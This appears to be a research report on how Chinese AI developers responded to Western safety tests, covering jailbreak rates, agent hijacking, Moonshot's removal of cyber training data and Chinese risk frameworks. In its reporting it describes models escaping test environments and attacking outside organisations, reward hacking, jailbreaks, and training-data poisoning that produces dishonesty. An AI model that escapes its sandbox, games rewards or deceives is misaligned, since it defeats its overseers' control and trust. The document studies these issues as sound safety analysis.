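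Retraining is the right kind of test for an open-weight developer, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it in the same way. CAISI measured misuse of GLM-5.2 by prompting alone, so results from Z.ai's own retraining tests could add evidence that CAISI did not collect. Z.ai gave no scores in its answer, but it said it had released the same version it tested, which would make the scores more useful if it published them.

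**Use inside the company.** A model can cause harm before its release if employees give it access to internal systems. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had formal risk rules for internal use, though less strict ones than for public release. It ticked five safeguards:

- filters against misuse, including for cyber and biological risks
- restricted access to versions of the model trained without refusals
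- logs of all internal use, kept for at least 30 days
- analysis of those logs for abnormal activity
- live monitoring of suspicious outputs

xAI reported only the logs and said it had no formal risk rules for internal use. If Zhipu's answers are accurate, its internal controls were stronger than xAI's, although it got a lower overall grade in that edition.

Zhipu said that in an emergency it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and could quickly tighten safeguards or switch off functions such as web browsing. It said it had tested both in the past year. It also claimed to have a written emergency plan with a named commander, and a 24-hour line to government agencies. The only listed measure it didn't tick was a full live drill. These arrangements make sense for a service that Zhipu runs itself, but Zhipu can't use them to recall copies of an open-weight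 model that people have already downloaded.

Zhipu was also the only one of the three companies with a written rule requiring it to tell an outside authority if a model proved too dangerous to release. The rule requires Zhipu to notify regulators, but not the public. This fits the Chinese system, in which companies report to the state, and it may well be a better safeguard than OpenAI and xAI had. But Zhipu would not have to tell foreign users of the model.

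Zhipu said that it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice. The Future of Life Institute evidently disagreed, since it was still asking for one a year later. Zhipu may have been counting a shorter or more general document, but it did not name one in its answer.

When asked how it would keep a future human-level AI controllable, Zhipu (now Z.ai) said it had an internal plan but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. This isn't a good reason for secrecy, since outside experts can only improve such a plan if they see it before the company needs it. The company's chief executive has since gone further than most of his competitors by signing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support, as Cumming notes. The company still got an F for existential safety in the following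 summer's index.

Zhipu chose "prefer not to answer" for the opening question on whistleblowing and so skipped the whole section (Future of Life Institute, 2025). As a result, the survey doesn't show whether a Zhipu employee who thought a model unsafe could report it without being punished. Companies could also say that they had a policy but kept it private, as xAI did. In the winter edition, Z.ai also chose "prefer not to answer" (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

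The company also declined to describe its safety research team, calling the matter confidential. xAI had disclosed that it employed only four people for this work. Zhipu endorsed two of three principles about keeping a model's reasoning readable to humans, but not the one that would require companies to disclose the training methods they apply to that reasoning.

The survey answers address part of the index's criticism, which is mainly about missing information, but not CAISI's later criticism of how GLM-5.2 behaved in tests.

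### DeepSeek's own tests of R1

DeepSeek's most substantial publication on safety is the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. By then R1 had been drawing criticism for eight months. One early comparison, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini. Excessive detail made many of those answers worse.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek tried to make the model safer. The company collected 106,000 prompts with answers written by models and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. It used these to train a second model to score answers for safety, then rewarded R1 for answers that scored well. The scoring covered R1's visible reasoning as well as its final answer, which matters because a model can reveal dangerous information in its reasoning before it refuses.

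DeepSeek used the rewards for general helpfulness and safety only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of reinforcement learning. It had found that with more steps the model could learn to exploit the scoring instead of improving. The small number of steps somewhat supports Hartford's view that DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak because they had less safety training, though it is only a rough measure of effort.

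For its main safety test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It ran R1 both alone and with the "risk control system" that protects its online service. That system checks conversations for risky words and uses another DeepSeek model to determine whether to block the answer. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreak prompts added to the questions.

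On its own, R1 gave unsafe answers to about 25% of the plain questions and about 86% of the jailbroken ones. With the risk control system, the figures were about 9% and 4%. R1 with the system probably did better on the jailbroken questions because jailbreak prompts often look suspicious and are easier to catch. Under the same jailbreaks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave unsafe answers about 26% of the time and o1 about 12%.

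DeepSeek's result for unfiltered R1 is close to the 94% that CAISI reported for R1-0528 about two weeks later. The two tests used different questions, attacks and versions of the model, so the closeness may be partly luck. Even so, CAISI's jailbreak finding is very hard to dismiss as an American invention, because DeepSeek had just published a similar one. DeepSeek's result also counts against Chinese officials' claim that American criticism is a smear.

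The paper also contains the best defence of DeepSeek's service. If the filter works as well against new attacks as it did in the company's own test, people who use the official app are much safer than CAISI's figure might suggest. CAISI never tested the app, so the two results don't conflict. Someone who downloads the weights gets the 86% version, without the filter. DeepSeek sensibly advised developers who host the model to add similar controls, but a criminal who wants the model's help will ignore that advice.

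DeepSeek's tests are limited as an answer to Western critics. They covered chatbot answers, not agents, so they don't address the charge that R1-0528 was easy to hijack. The paper also came out before CAISI's report, so it can't be responding to it. It more closely answers the earlier tests by Cisco and others, even if journal reviewers had more to do with its publication than those critics did.

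### Safety results in later technical reports

The SemiAnalysis review suggests that other Chinese developers mostly haven't followed the pattern of DeepSeek's paper. Z.ai, for example, published no safeguard or hijacking scores for GLM-5.2, and such omissions leave the criticism unanswered.

Alibaba is a partial exception. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credited the company with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what developers or users want. The institute also described two layers of safety work, one by the team that builds the Qwen models and one by Alibaba's security department. A company can therefore give graders information to assess even if it ignores the survey. But these disclosures cover what a model might do unprompted and do not address the jailbreak and hijacking tests, which measure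 what an attacker can make it do.

### The AIIA commitments

Chinese companies have made their broadest safety promises to a domestic industry body. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed the AI Industry Alliance's safety commitments. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories. The companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can and can't do.

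*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Chinese commitments with those sixteen companies had made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier. The two texts are often similar and sometimes identical. Both include red-teaming for severe threats. The Chinese text goes further on data security and has a line about open-source models, which is useful because Chinese companies release so many of them.

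The Chinese text is weaker on the most dangerous capabilities. The Seoul signatories promised to define limits that a model must not cross and to say what they would do if one came close. A company can keep every promise in the Chinese document without deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. The index later gave Chinese companies failing grades for a similar gap. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen limits like those in the Seoul commitments as too restrictive when it wanted to encourage the industry.

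These commitments can't be a reply to the criticism of R1, because the companies signed them a month before its release. Jailbreaking was already a known problem, though. Singer mentions reports that an earlier DeepSeek model had given a user a recipe for methamphetamine.

Foreign opinion mattered to the organisers. The *AI Security and Safety Commitments*, the version issued by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), calls self-discipline a foundation for "gaining the trust of the international community". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, led the work on both versions.

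In July 2025, seven months after signing the commitments, DeepSeek and other large companies used a CAICT website to publish accounts of how they had carried them out. Many voluntary pledges produce less than this, so the accounts are some evidence that the commitments were not only for show. DeepSeek gave its account to CAICT, a Chinese state institute, in the same month that the Future of Life Institute reported receiving no survey answers from the company.

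Describing their procedures can help Chinese companies answer the complaint that they say nothing about safety, but it can't refute a measured jailbreak rate. DeepSeek had promised to red-team its models, and two months after describing its work it published an 86% failure rate for R1 without a filter. The company had evidently done the testing, but an old V3.2 jailbreak worked on V4 Pro in 2026, which suggests that it did not change enough afterwards.

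### Why so little in public?

None of the companies has explained its silence. There are at least four plausible reasons, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

Lawyers might well advise a company accused of distillation and threatened with sanctions to say as little as possible about how it trains its models. Zhipu showed similar caution when it refused to name its testers or describe its safety team, although it cited confidentiality only for the safety team. Legal caution explains silence about distillation better than silence about jailbreaks, since a company can publish a refusal rate without revealing where its training data came from.

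Chinese developers work closely with the government. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, which also guides the AI Industry Alliance, and Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's founder to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached several Chinese companies, but only Zhipu signed. Within months, seventeen companies signed a similar text in China. Officials may have preferred companies to make their promises through a domestic body, or the companies may have felt safer doing so.

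There is no direct evidence that officials ordered the companies to stay silent. A general ban is unlikely, since Z.ai has answered an American nonprofit's questions three times and DeepSeek published R1's weaknesses in a British journal. Officials may still discourage replies to the US government in particular, and companies may be glad to let the Foreign Ministry speak for them.

A shortage of staff could explain why a company didn't rerun CAISI's tests, which takes specialists and computing power, but it is a poor explanation for leaving the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire blank. The winter edition had only 34 questions, and xAI completed the previous one with four people working on safety. Z.ai has about a thousand employees and answered every time, while the far larger Alibaba did not.

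The best-supported explanation for not answering the survey is that answering does little for a company's grade. Survey engagement is one of the 37 indicators in the summer 2026 index, but Z.ai, which answered, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

Silence hasn't driven customers away either. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose steeply in 2025, even as security firms repeatedly reported that the models were easy to jailbreak. A detailed reply would have drawn attention to the fault and invited follow-up questions. DeepSeek doesn't seem to want publicity anyway, since it didn't immediately reply to Reuters even about its export registration.

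## Did Moonshot change its Kimi models after Western safety tests?

Moonshot changed a model, but it isn't known to have said that Western tests played any part in the decision. On 23 October 2026, three months after British and American testers published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills, the company announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The removal had a small measured effect and doesn't address the testers' complaint that K3's safeguards let it do offensive cyber work.

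### What testers found in K2.5 and K3

One complaint was about missing information. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (2026) noted that Moonshot had released the model without a safety evaluation. A company can answer this complaint by publishing its safety results, even if they are bad.

Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and said in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that it would release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

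In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 averaged 17 of 32 steps but, more worryingly, completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. Four closed models had already completed the attack, and the most capable of them succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts.

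The security firm Irregular reached a similar conclusion with different tests. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model in the firm's evaluations to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and closed models began solving its challenges only in early 2026, so K3 was months behind them on this test. K3 had no verified success on a harder set of challenges, which involves open-ended vulnerability research on real targets.

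These capability results gave Moonshot little criticism to answer, since they put K3 well behind the best American models. The institutes' main criticism was that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and offensive operations. In August researchers at the American firm Frontier Security said K3 had also escaped a test environment, and Moonshot did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

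By then anyone could download K3, because Moonshot had released the weights on 27 July as promised (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Moonshot could not have retrained the model in the four days between the joint assessment and the release, but it could have postponed the release.

### What Moonshot changed in K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises the new model mainly for coding, 3D modelling and financial research. It also has a section on cybersecurity, which Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as the company expanded post-training, the later stages of training that turn a general model into a useful assistant or agent.

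Moonshot traced the skill to security material in its mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Mid-training comes between a model's first broad training and its final tuning, and in reinforcement learning a model earns rewards for completing tasks. For the open-weight release, the company removed the security-related data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

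Maier takes this to mean that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, which is a generous reading. Security material can slip unnoticed into a huge collection of code, but someone has to choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and a model that practises vulnerability research will get better at it. So Moonshot had probably chosen some of the training it later removed.

Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", The Indian Express reported. It also argued that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

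Moonshot measured the effect with an internal test called xdev-bench-hard, built from recently disclosed vulnerabilities in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program with its usual protections switched on. It has three attempts at each task to write the most serious kind of exploit, which K3 never managed on ExploitBench.

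A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the data removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. The released model still solves about four in five tasks, which matters more to an attacker than the doubling of the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%.

K3.1 Pro is also much better at these tasks than its predecessor, K3, which solved 33.3% of them, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the filtering, the new model would have gained 57 points over K3. The filtering removed fewer than ten of those points, about a sixth of the gain. K3.1 Pro is less dangerous than it might have been, but it is still a more capable hacking tool than K3, the model the institutes criticised.

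### How much do the figures prove?

Moonshot hasn't published the test, and nobody outside the company had verified the result when it was announced. Another problem is that the test seems tiny, since Moonshot's five known results are all fractions that a test with 21 tasks would produce. The table lists them beside ExploitBench scores, most of which come from a table, apparently Moonshot's own, in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

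| Model | Moonshot's internal test | Tasks solved, if there are 21 | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 | 32.2% (UK AISI and CAISI) |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 | no score given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without data removal | 90.5% | 19 | no score given |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | no score given | | 83.0% |
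| Claude Opus 5.5 | no score given | | 91.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | no score given | | 100% |

A test of 42 tasks could give the same percentages, but only if all five models happened to solve an even number of them. If there are 21, the unfiltered version failed two and the released model failed four. If those six failures had been split at random between the two versions, a gap at least this wide would have appeared about two times in three. The filtering may well have worked, since a model with less practice at a skill ought to be worse at it, but this result is very weak evidence that it did.

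The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro is too large to explain in the same way, and the ExploitBench results also suggest an increase. The two ExploitBench scores come from different testers and probably different settings, so the difference between them is not a valid measure of progress.

Outsiders can now measure how well the released model hacks, but to measure the effect of the filtering they would also need the unfiltered version. Moonshot could hardly publish that version without defeating the purpose of the filtering, but it could let an outside institute test both versions privately, or publish enough of xdev-bench-hard for others to judge the tasks.

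Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because few developers report how a safety measure changed a dangerous skill. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably have left out the 81.0%. The disclosure also partly addresses the complaint about K2.5, although one cyber result is much less than a full safety evaluation.

### Which frontier?

Moonshot's stated aim is easier to meet than it sounds, because the "absolute frontier" includes the best closed models. K3.1 Pro meets it on ExploitBench, where it is 8 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and 25 behind GPT-6 Astra. According to Maier, Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is plausible, but the gap is small, since K3.1 Pro's reported 74.7% is just below the 76.2% that the leading American models averaged in July. Colville's *Closing in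 on Mythos 5* likewise puts K3.1 Pro only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cyber benchmark, despite the data removal.

Comparisons with other open-weight models matter more for an attacker who wants to avoid the filters on closed services. K3.1 Pro scores 20 points above GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's internal test, but the difference may be a single task. Moonshot has therefore kept its promise about the absolute frontier while releasing one of the best open-weight models for writing exploits, and possibly the best.

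It's also unclear whether the filtering was needed to keep that promise, because the unfiltered version might have trailed the closed models too. The table can't settle this because it has no internal test scores for the closed models and no ExploitBench score for the unfiltered version.

Moonshot's principle also ties the limit to the frontier, so the limit rises as the frontier advances. The company could release open weights with almost any hacking skill once closed models had been ahead for long enough. Moonshot argues that capability should spread gradually, which has some merit because defenders can use the closed models first to find and fix flaws. But this helps large software companies that patch quickly more than it helps a hospital or a small business with old software, which may still be vulnerable long after the open model arrives.

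### Could someone train the skill back in?

Removing training data is a sensible safeguard for an open-weight model, because restoring knowledge the model never acquired is harder than stripping out its refusals. The best evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's pretraining data, the text it learns from first. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of training meant to restore that knowledge. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia text didn't restore it either, although it weakened some safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

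Moonshot's version will probably be less effective. *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data before the model had learned anything, while Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, which could already write exploits. Moonshot's filtering can only have limited what the model learned afterwards. Hacking skills are also harder to separate from harmless ones than knowledge of biological weapons is. A model that understands memory errors well enough to repair them already has much of the knowledge needed to exploit them, and Moonshot deliberately kept the coding tasks that teach this.

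Retraining a model of this size would be expensive. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and IT之家 estimates that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at standard precision and 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed. That rules out ordinary home computers and makes retraining hard for most individuals. A government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware, but it might not think the remaining few points were worth the cost when 81.0% of the tasks were already solved.

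### Since the weights came out

Moonshot released the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, the deadline it had promised, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The licence allows anyone to use, modify, retrain and redistribute the model, with two reported conditions for large businesses. Companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products must display the model's name. Neither condition limits what people may use the model for.

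IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, an outside evaluation that judges agents by how well they serve real users. The ranking doesn't measure hacking or refusals.

No independent test of K3.1 Pro's cyber skills or safeguards appears to have come out by late November. On 23 November the Israeli firm A Security published a test of seven models, including two of K3.1 Pro's Chinese rivals, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the vulnerabilities planted in purpose-built web applications, more than any of the closed models tested, at $0.81 per confirmed finding. GLM-5.3 found 86%. The test used A Security's own system of agents, so the results partly reflect that system. Even so, they show that one company can achieve little by holding back,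 because if K3.1 Pro proves slightly worse at hacking, an attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead.

### Did Western tests cause the change?

The institutes' assessment could have influenced Moonshot. The institutes tested K3's exploit writing in July, and in October Moonshot announced a measure aimed at the same skill and reported a test of it. Moonshot therefore had time to read the assessment and change at least part of the training of K3's successor.

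But Moonshot didn't address the institutes' criticism, which was that K3 would attempt offensive work. The obvious response would have been to train the next model to refuse such work. The accounts by Maier, Constantin and The Indian Express describe a reduction in what K3.1 Pro can do and mention no change in what it refuses. A developer of open-weight models might reasonably prefer to reduce capability, but Moonshot isn't reported to have defended that choice to the institutes.

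Moonshot's explanation suggests that its own findings prompted the change. It saw the skill grow during training and looked for the source. The jump from 33.3% to 90.5% on its internal test would have been a good reason to act even if no foreign institute had tested K3.

China's draft export controls are a less likely cause of the filtering, because they came out only a week before the announcement and Moonshot would have needed longer than that to filter the data, train the model and test it. The draft does cover AI hacking tools, so it may have affected how Moonshot presented its work, or Moonshot may have known about the controls in advance. A Chinese company has more to fear from its own government than from a critical report by CAISI, particularly when its main product is a model that foreigners download.

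General alarm about AI hacking fits Moonshot's wording better. By August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reported that their models had escaped from test environments, and in some cases the models had attacked outside organisations. Moonshot's stated aim concerns how open weights affect hacking capability worldwide, which is the worry these incidents raised. It doesn't refer to any particular fault in K3.

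Political pressure from Washington could also have contributed. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and copying Anthropic's model. The possibility of sanctions gave Moonshot a reason to look responsible, whatever it thought of the institutes' tests.

These causes could easily have worked together, and the joint assessment was part of the general alarm. After Western institutes had tested the hacking capability of Moonshot's previous model, the company reportedly said it had decided that its open weights should not extend the frontier of that capability. But nobody has shown that it would have acted differently without those tests.

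## What have Chinese safety researchers said and measured?

Chinese researchers have mostly confirmed the Western finding that Chinese models were easy to jailbreak in 2025. Two months before CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, a state think tank rated most of the Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai coding models it tested as medium or high risk. Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, found that only American models resisted jailbreaks consistently. Neither group presented its work as a reply to CAISI. Researchers at Fudan University did answer a specific American document, but on the subject of distillation.

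### A state think tank's tests of coding models

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, released ratings of 15 open-source coding models in July 2025 and published the full results that November. Nine of the models came from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's ChinAI newsletter.

CAICT had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code, and looked for ordinary mistakes as well as misuse, such as writing malware. According to Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used advanced prompt attacks. They resisted requests to rewrite code maliciously 53.7% of the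 time.

CAICT's 32.7% figure isn't directly comparable with the 94% CAISI reported for DeepSeek's R1-0528. CAICT counted only attack code that worked, whereas CAISI counted responses that complied with malicious requests, and a model can comply but write code that fails. The refusal rate under prompt attacks is closer to CAISI's measure, and it implies that more than 60% of those requests were not refused.

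CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". It left most of the detailed results anonymous, which makes them far less useful to anyone choosing a model. Only four models were rated low risk or controllable, so at least five of Alibaba's nine must have been rated medium or high risk. Readers can't tell from the totals whether any DeepSeek or Z.ai models were.

CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group also tested the full-size DeepSeek R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning touched on "sensitive" categories, which in China can include politics as well as dangerous knowledge. Separately, CAICT reported that harmful answers from a Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% when testers tried to induce them. But it didn't name the model, and the rate could have been very low before it tripled.

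Researchers at Peking University found that some prompts could make R1 reason endlessly, according to ChinAI. Both the harmless prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" and random characters could have this effect. An attacker could presumably use such prompts to waste the computing power of any service running the model.

### Concordia's jailbreak scores

Concordia AI's monitoring platform covers 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, the group used StrongReject, a benchmark with 31 jailbreak methods that gives higher scores for stronger safeguards. Forty percent of the models scored above 80 and 20% scored below 60, according to the group's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Only the Claude and GPT families stayed above 80 throughout.

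Concordia's results support CAISI's ranking of DeepSeek below its American reference models, but they also show that CAISI's comparison made American AI as a whole look safer than it is. All four reference models came from OpenAI or Anthropic, the two developers that did best in Concordia's test. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok did not stay above 80 either. CAISI's 8% jailbreak rate for American models therefore probably reflects the best American safeguards rather than typical ones.

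Other Chinese tests give a wide range of jailbreak rates. *ForesightSafety Bench*, from Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing, includes two later DeepSeek models.

| Tester | Model | What the tester counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Responses to malicious requests under a common jailbreak | 94% |
| DeepSeek | R1 without its filter | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks | About 86% |
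| CAICT | Coding models from three Chinese companies | Requests not refused under advanced prompt attacks | More than 60% |
| Zeng's institute | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Successful jailbreaks | 9.6% |
| Zeng's institute | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Successful jailbreaks | 45.3% |

DeepSeek may have improved its safeguards by the time it released V3.2, or the Beijing attacks may have been weaker. Either way, the 9.6% is not very reassuring, because a working jailbreak for V3.2 was circulating on social media. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a low average over many methods can hide a serious weakness. Concordia's scores have the same limitation. The table has no figures on agent hijacking, so it doesn't help check CAISI's claim that R1-0528 was 12 times as easy to hijack.

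Concordia found weak safeguards against biological misuse in models from many developers. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused less than 20%. Open-weight models were generally about as safe as closed ones in Concordia's tests, except in biology, where they scored notably lower. CAISI later found a similar difference between GLM-5.2 and closed American models.

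Concordia's later reports suggest that safeguards against misuse improved as the models became more capable. According to the headline of its May 2026 report in AI Safety in China, misuse safeguards had improved, but there had been no progress on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI. The first finding fits CAISI's finding two months later that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had just launched a new version of the platform, so a change of method may explain part of the rise.

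### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assessed whether models had become dangerous enough to require stronger controls. It covered 18 models, eight of them Chinese, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, and assigned models to three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use with monitoring, those in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and those in the red zone should not be developed or deployed further until the risk falls.

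| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Could not rule out yellow for most models |
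| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

R1-0528 could be in the green zone for cyberattacks and still answer 94% of CAISI's malicious requests, because the zone depended on whether a model could carry out attacks. A model with weak safeguards becomes more dangerous as its hacking skills improve, so the July 2025 result is weak evidence of how dangerous the models of 2026 are.

The zones are hard to reconcile with publishing a model's weights. The laboratory wanted controlled deployment for yellow models, but a developer loses control once anyone can download the weights. Thirteen of the 18 models were open-weight, so several models in the yellow zone for persuasion must have been open-weight too. Under a strict reading of the laboratory's rule, some developers should not have released their weights without restrictions.

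The laboratory's capability results are also broadly consistent with CAISI's finding that American models were ahead in 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini beat R1-0528 on six of the 11 benchmarks in the laboratory's table, tied on two and lost on three. The gap was widest on the two agent benchmarks, GAIA (61.2 to 50.3) and USACO (62.9 to 47.9).

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the assessment with 13 newer models, including Kimi K2, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but none from DeepSeek. It also extended the laboratory's cyberattack benchmark, PACEbench, to 32 simulated environments. In a separate set of hacking puzzles, the models solved easy and medium tasks but failed when they had to plan over many steps. They rarely corrected their own errors, so they often succeeded on the first try or not at all.

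Kimi K3 passed this limit in July 2026, when it completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts in the joint British and American test. This doesn't contradict the Shanghai researchers' result, because they had only tested models available by the end of January.

Liu and colleagues also found that contaminating just 1 to 5% of the training data can make a model dishonest in subjects unrelated to the bad data. This matters for open-weight models because many people train them further on data that the original developer never sees.

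### What Chinese experts concede about open weights

Some of Z.ai's staff accept the premise behind the Western worry about open weights. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), five people from Concordia and three from Z.ai write that users can strip out a model's safeguards, and that the developer can't take the weights back or see who is misusing a downloaded model.

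Tse and colleagues conclude that developers of open-weight models need a wider margin of safety and should respond to a dangerous capability earlier, because they can't rely on filters or account bans after release. They note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

They also argue that openness has safety benefits, since outsiders can examine the models and defenders can run them on their own computers. For example, in July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents after finding more restricted American models less useful, according to The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The investigation probably required a model that would help with at least some requests involving exploits, but attackers can benefit from that help too.

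The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. This omission is questionable because they also stress that nobody can withdraw a released model, and withdrawal is one of the more obvious responses if a model starts to behave dangerously. The framework came out only in November 2026, so it is too early to know whether Z.ai will follow it.

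Researchers at other Chinese companies have been frank about the faults of AI agents. A DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that agents' behaviour can be "untrustworthy", according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). In June Alibaba's Qwen team described reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended, as "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective", as quoted in Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. These papers are about agents that go wrong without an attacker, so they don't address CAISI's hijacking tests. But they show that Chinese developers discuss serious safety problems in technical papers, even when they say nothing to reporters.

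Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the dangers that American companies were debating, and said developers "may need to speed up their pace" to feel them. K3's simulated attack suggests that at least some of those dangers had already reached China. Jailbreaks and hijacking don't require a frontier model.

Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, thinks Chinese and American experts broadly agree on what the risks are. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes his view that they differ over how to frame and prioritise them. CAICT's November 2025 report supports his view. In it, CAICT acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon. The report didn't discuss biological or nuclear weapons, which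 surprised Concordia because CAICT's president had called such risks important.

### Fudan's answer to the distillation memo

Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) responds to the White House memo of 23 April 2026, in which Michael Kratsios alleged industrial-scale distillation. The analysis argues that distillation is a normal technique and that Washington has turned a commercial dispute into a security issue. It doesn't discuss jailbreaks or hijacking, so it has no bearing on CAISI's safety results.

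The Fudan researchers' best argument is that distillation can't explain everything Chinese developers have achieved. A model's answers don't reveal the design of its network or how to run it cheaply. They point to DeepSeek's methods for reducing the cost of handling long texts, which its engineers had to develop another way. But a company can design its own network and still train the model on a competitor's answers to improve its skills.

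They also accuse the Americans of double standards. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley used output from GPT models to build Alpaca and Vicuna, and the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 without saying so at first. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

But Cursor is a weak comparison, because Moonshot had published the weights for others to use. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Fudan researchers report that accusation without disputing the number or explaining the accounts. They also cite the popularity of Chinese models with developers, but a popular model could still have been trained on a competitor's outputs.

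### Is Chinese safety work overlooked or undisclosed?

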